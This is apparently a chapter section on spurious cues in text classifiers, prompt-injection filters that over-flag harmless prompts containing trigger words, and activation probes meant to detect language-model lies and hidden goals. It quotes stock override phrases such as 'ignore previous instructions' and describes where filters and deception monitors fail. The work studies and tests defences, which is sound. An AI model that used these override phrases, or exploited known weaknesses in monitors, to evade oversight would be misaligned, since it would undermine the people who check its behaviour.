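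Gender and opinion had two or three values in these tests, while a place-name cue may have thousands. A developer could average over a sample of towns, but would have to check that the result did not depend on which towns were sampled. The developer would also need to know the cue in advance and have an editor that changes only the cue. The underlying model still relies on the cue, so the errors return if anyone uses the model without the correction.

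### Why repairs leave some cues behind

Masking can remove information that the classifier needs. A classifier for a depot that serves Harwick needs the town's name, and in the earnings-call experiment, replacing names and numbers made predictions of credit downgrades less accurate. Replacing only the cues that failed a test removes less useful information than masking every name and figure.

A marker can also turn many weak cues into a strong one. In the invented data, no small town appeared in more than six messages, but 75% of the messages that named a small town were urgent. Replacing every name with "SMALL TOWN" creates a single marker that appears 360 times and has the same association with urgency. Similarly, Murayama and colleagues found that in Constraint, two URL placeholders in a row had the highest score of any two-word phrase for real posts, and 77% of their occurrences were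 in such posts. Deleting a name together with the words that introduce it avoids the marker, but the shorter sentence may still show that something is missing.

When one cue is removed, a classifier may rely on other words instead. In the COVID-19 experiment, country names became prominent only after the team removed the URLs. Similarly, a classifier could use Reuters house style to identify the agency's articles after its name is removed.

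Balancing every word so that none predicts the label still leaves spurious cues, because a model can memorise combinations of words. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates this with four training texts: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, but a model that memorises the pairs may label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

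Balancing the pairs as well would leave nothing to learn from these texts, because each pair would appear equally often with both labels. The same is true of longer texts if every combination of words is balanced, up to the length of the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some imperfect associations are worth learning. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader can sensibly guess how the recipient feels when the text doesn't say.

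They accept that balancing can still reduce some spurious correlations and improve performance on new data, but they argue against trying to remove all of them. For a working classifier, their argument supports balancing the town names that people have judged irrelevant to the label, but not the word "trapped".

### Retesting the repaired model

The developer should choose the tests and the acceptable results before making the repair. Otherwise, they can easily stop at the first version that looks better, or excuse a drop in performance after seeing it. The final test data must also stay separate from any group-labelled data used to tune the repair.

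Accuracy on the original test set should fall if the cue was helping there, so how much loss to accept needs some thought. Suppose the earlier classifier, which is 98% accurate when the cue agrees with the label and 55% accurate when it doesn't, is repaired and becomes 90% accurate in both cases.

| Share of cases in which cue and label agree | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96% | 90% |
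| 50% | 77% | 90% |
| 20% | 64% | 90% |

This repair would fail a rule that allowed a loss of only two points on the first row, but the original model is better only if the cue and label agree in more than about 81% of cases. Developers can set one limit for the familiar test set and another for a test set in which the cue carries no information. The second limit better shows whether the repair has damaged the model's use of genuine evidence.

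With those limits written down, the retest can follow the same order as the original tests:

1. **Repeat the ablation.** Use the same texts, edits and matched controls on both models. Add names that played no part in the repair.
2. **Repeat the conflict-case test.** Report accuracy when the cue agrees with the label, when it conflicts and when it is absent, along with worst-group accuracy. Include edited texts in which the cue stays and the correct label changes.
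3. **Repeat the outside-source test.** Use the same held-back publishers, regions or periods, and check with a cue-only baseline that the cue does not predict the label there too.
4. **Look for substitutes.** Run the attribution method again, then remove the old cue and any new suspects together. If the joint effect is large, another cue may have taken over.
5. **Repeat the training.** Train the original and repaired versions several times with different random starts. A difference smaller than the usual variation between runs is weak evidence that the repair worked.

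The first test needs a limit on the size of the remaining effect, because a result may be "not significant" only because the test used too few messages. Suppose the developer repeats the earlier ablation on the same 400 messages and will accept an effect of at most 0.03 on the probability of "urgent", in either direction. If the differences still have a standard deviation of 0.35, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.034 on each side, so even a measured effect of zero would not show that the remaining effect is within the limit. Showing that would take about 525 messages if the measured effect were zero, and more if it were not.

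Some repairs also make a swap test too easy. If a preprocessing step turns both "Harwick" and "Tarnley" into LOCATION, the model receives the same text each time and must give the same answer. Averaging over edited versions has much the same effect. The retest should therefore cover the whole system that users will use, and include misspelled names, hashtags and towns that the recogniser tends to miss. If the model falls outside any of the limits, the developer can try another repair, but should keep a fresh set of texts for the next final test.

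## Prompt filters and lie detectors that react to surface wording

Classifiers meant to make language models safer can also learn shortcuts. A prompt-injection filter checks text before it reaches a language model and blocks attempts to override the developer's instructions. Researchers have also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect when the model is lying.

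Prompt filters and lie detectors are harder to test than film-review classifiers for two reasons. First, real attacks and lies by models are scarce, so developers often generate the harmful examples, and recurring patterns in the generated text can become cues, much as stock phrases did in reward-model data. Second, nearly all inputs in use are harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate (the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags) can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

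### Trigger words in harmless prompts

Attacks often tell a model to "ignore previous instructions", but a programmer may also ask whether to ignore a warning in some code. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, found that a leading open-source filter, ProtectAIv2, classified a question like this as an attack. They built a test set called NotInject to measure how often such errors happen:

1. They ranked words by frequency in a set of attacks and in a set of harmless prompts, and picked out words that ranked much higher among the attacks.
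2. A language model and three people with security expertise removed words that had no particular connection with attacks.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences containing the remaining words, and people checked the results. There are 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three.

Each of the four open-source filters tested wrongly flagged more than 40% of these 339 harmless prompts. A filter that never flagged anything would score 100% on NotInject, so a NotInject score means little unless we also know how many attacks the filter catches. Two other systems, LakeraGuard and LlamaGuard3, did well on NotInject but less well at catching attacks.

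Some newer safety classifiers make far fewer of these errors. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Granite was the most affected of them, and its false-alarm rate rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three. Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5%, and LLaDA-Guard had no false alarms. With 339 prompts, a true rate of up to about 0.9% on prompts like these could still produce a result of zero.

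#### Separating the word from the rest of the prompt

NotInject alone cannot show that the trigger words cause the errors, because its prompts may differ from ordinary ones in other ways. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* therefore describes an insertion test with three versions of each harmless prompt: one unchanged, one with a trigger word such as "sudo" or "override", and one with a random technical word of similar length and the same part of speech. According to the paper, adding a single trigger word raised false refusals by up to 50%, while adding a matched word did not.

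The design is good, but the paper gives no rates for the matched words. Its detailed results instead compare nearly 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts with the 113 NotInject prompts that have three trigger words. For stand-alone filters, the paper also gives the rates after deleting the trigger words.

| Stand-alone filter | Ordinary prompts flagged | NotInject prompts flagged | Flagged after deleting the triggers |
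|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last column is the best evidence about the effect of the trigger words themselves. ProtectAIv2 flagged NotInject prompts 40 percentage points more often than ordinary ones, and deleting the trigger words removed 30 of those points. LakeraGuard had a larger gap, 49 points, but deletion removed only 11, so most of its false alarms must have another cause. For Deepset, deletion changed the result for only one prompt. The test lacks a matched control that deletes other words from the same prompts.

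The paper also tested language models that developers had fine-tuned with StruQ and SecAlign, two methods for making models resist attacks. It asked each model whether a given prompt was an attack.

| Model | Ordinary prompts flagged | NotInject prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 2.2% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 0.7% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 0.0% | 15.9% |
| Mistral, no defence | 0.9% | 2.7% |
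| Mistral with StruQ | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The paper's text reports increases of 40 to 50% for both kinds of defence, but in these results only two stand-alone filters come close. The largest increase for a fine-tuned model is 16 points. The counts are also small, with the three Llama models flagging 8, 14 and 18 of the 113 prompts.

Fine-tuned models had a bigger problem with position. When a prompt contained two unrelated exam questions, Mistral with StruQ gave no usable answer to 2.4% of the first questions and 62.2% of the second. Without the defence, the figures were 2.7% and 2.3%. Llama with StruQ failed on 90% of second questions, but that result is harder to interpret because the test put Llama's second question in a separate input field, and StruQ trains models to prioritise the instruction field over other data.

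### A repair that works only on familiar prompts

Li and Liu tested their own filter, InjecGuard, on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the filter flagged revealed a bias. To correct these biases, they had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts containing combinations of the flagged tokens and added the prompts to the training data. InjecGuard's average accuracy on attacks, ordinary prompts and NotInject was over 83%.

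However, the same language model generated both the new training prompts and NotInject, using the same instructions and the same pattern of one, two or three trigger words. A filter could learn to recognise that style as harmless without learning to judge the trigger words correctly in other prompts.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested whether this kind of repair carries over to other prompts. They trained several filters and measured false alarms on two sets of harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system prompts. One set had 600 prompts written for the benchmark, and the other had 872 prompts from public collections, selected by topic without looking at any filter's predictions. They then added 419 harmless prompts, similar to the written ones, to the training data and retrained two filters.

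| Filter | Public prompts flagged: before / after | Written prompts flagged: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 31.4% / 31.0% | 48.1% / 0.1% |
| DistilBERT | 46.1% / 39.0% | 48.4% / 1.2% |

The repair almost eliminated false alarms on the written prompts but had no measurable effect on DeBERTa with the public ones. DistilBERT improved by seven points on the public prompts, but differences between training runs could explain that. A developer who retested only on written prompts would have concluded that both filters were fixed. Adding public prompts to the training data might work better, but Shire and Kim did not try it.

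The usual test score would not have revealed the problem either. Before the repair, DeBERTa had an F1 of 0.988 on the ordinary test set and flagged only 1.2% of its harmless prompts. GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased every harmless prompt that the test set took from public collections, so the 872 public prompts may differ from those in style as well as subject. Style alone is unlikely to explain the false alarms on the public prompts, though, because DeBERTa's false-alarm rate ranged from 4.7% on one collection to 37.0% on another.

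#### What the filters may be reacting to

Shire and Kim also trained a logistic regression on words and word pairs so they could read its weights. Words such as "disregard", "instructions", "system" and "hidden" pushed predictions strongly towards "attack". Terms for overriding instructions appeared in 22.7% of the harmless public prompts. The model gave an injection probability of 0.717 to a prompt asking why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky.

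Multi-word constructions are part of the explanation, as well as individual words. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the public prompts with constructions such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", and 24.7% of the others. Deleting a list of trigger words would leave these constructions in place.

Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. In one training run, DeBERTa gave about a third of the harmless prompts across the two sets a score of at least 0.9, so they were not borderline cases. Shire and Kim tried every threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher, and the lowest average false-alarm rate DeBERTa reached on the public prompts was 22.6%.

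### Why small false-alarm rates matter

A false-alarm rate of 1% may seem low, but its effect depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its filter catches 98% of the attacks and flags 1% of the harmless prompts:

correct alarms = 1,000 × 0.98 = 980

false alarms = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

share of alarms that are correct = 980 / (980 + 9,990) ≈ 8.9%

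On a test set with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, the same filter would raise 980 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be correct. That share is much lower when harmless prompts are 999 times as common as attacks. Shire and Kim found the same effect with DeBERTa. If one prompt in ten were an attack, 89.3% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 7.0% if one in a thousand were.

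A shortcut makes this worse for some users. Suppose 2% of the harmless prompts in the example discuss security, and the filter flags 31% of those. The security prompts produce about 6,200 false alarms and the other harmless prompts produce about 9,800, so people who write about security receive 39% of the false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct falls to 5.8%.

For half of the alarms to be correct, the filter's false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms, so NotInject is much too small. Developers need a large sample of ordinary traffic to set the threshold, and separate sets of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects to find out whose prompts are wrongly flagged.

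### What lie-detection probes respond to

A probe's training data can contain spurious cues even though the probe does not take words as input directly. Many examples of lying come from instructing a model to lie, while the honest examples come from instructing it to be honest. A probe trained on them could detect the instruction instead of the lie.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes for truth, lies or deception. They asked language models questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. Each model answered truthfully as a helpful assistant and falsely when its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, told it to play a character such as a conspiracy theorist. The experimenters counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fitted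 the character.

In this first test, the system prompt alone is enough to tell which answers are false. The second test therefore put both answers after the same character's system prompt, so that only the answer varied. A third test checked whether probes respond to obedience rather than truth. For example, one prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the test compared the correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]".

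The table gives AUC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| What the probe trained on | Different system prompts | Same system prompt | Format test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
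| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe, with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The fourth probe did almost equally well whether the system prompts differed or matched. This makes sense because its training pairs shared a system prompt, so the probe could not use it to predict the label. But in those pairs, the true answer repeated information from the system prompt and the false one contradicted it. The probe may have learned to detect whether an answer fits the system prompt, which would explain its score of 0.032 on the format test.

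von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on simple facts, including questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. Its perfect format score is unsurprising, since the training data broke the link between truth and obedience. The 0.976 on characters it had not trained on is better evidence that the repair worked. Other spurious cues probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the format test and two similar tests, yet scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's system prompt.

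#### False alarms on jokes and rehearsals

A probe also needs a threshold to raise alarms. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms from two published deception probes at a fixed threshold. One probe was trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other on role-play. The test examples kept features of the original deceptive examples, such as false statements and role-play, but contained no attempt to deceive.

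In one example, a student's excuse about a grandmother's surgery became a line for an actor to recite, so the same words were now harmless. The probes falsely flagged between 87% and 100% of such recitals, sarcasm, answers in a "wrong answers only" game and counterfactual statements. Their false-alarm rates were below 36% when the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive line, or spoke as a visiting alien. When the model played a medieval peasant, the role-play probe had a false-alarm rate of 96% and the other probe had a rate of 4%.

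The high rates are evidence against using these probes to detect an intention to deceive. They would matter less for a tool meant to flag any false statement, since sarcastic answers and wrong guesses in a game are false. The low rate for the alien is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper's example answer correctly names Russia as the largest country. Gupta and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other probes or models.

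### Narrower targets and broader training data

One response is to train separate probes for different kinds of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, with each pair describing one type of deception, such as concealment, evasion or lying under pressure. Across ten datasets, the standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689. The best single alternative reached 0.721, and choosing the best type of probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

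The last figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each probe using its results on the same test data. A fairer check used generated examples of 16 known types of deception. The probe matched to each type beat the standard probe on 12 of them but was among the three best for only 8, so part of what the probes detect is common to several types. A developer who knows which kind of deception matters can still benefit from a matched probe, but should test it on harmless examples from the same setting. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, while a probe for overt lies did not.

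Broader training data has produced stronger results. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of source. They used equal numbers of honest and false examples and controlled for length and number of messages. Many of the transcripts end with a question about whether an earlier answer was accurate. The earlier answer and the reply can be honest or deceptive in any combination, so a deceptive answer is not always followed by a deceptive reply.

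They tested their best probes on AI agents that had received a hidden task alongside the user's, a setting absent from the training data. The probes had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. In another test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was a lie for one and true for the other. A probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995, and wording cannot explain this because the text was the same. (The two models had different training, so their activations may also differ in ways unrelated to lying.)

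At the chosen threshold, that probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. If one statement in a thousand were a lie, the same rate as the attacks in the earlier example, about 97% of its alarms would be false. Such a probe could still help choose which transcripts a slower monitor or a person should check, but automatically blocking everything it flags would mostly block honest statements.

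A small change in the threshold can also greatly change how much a detector catches. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false statements by AI agents, which had an AUC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it flagged 1%.
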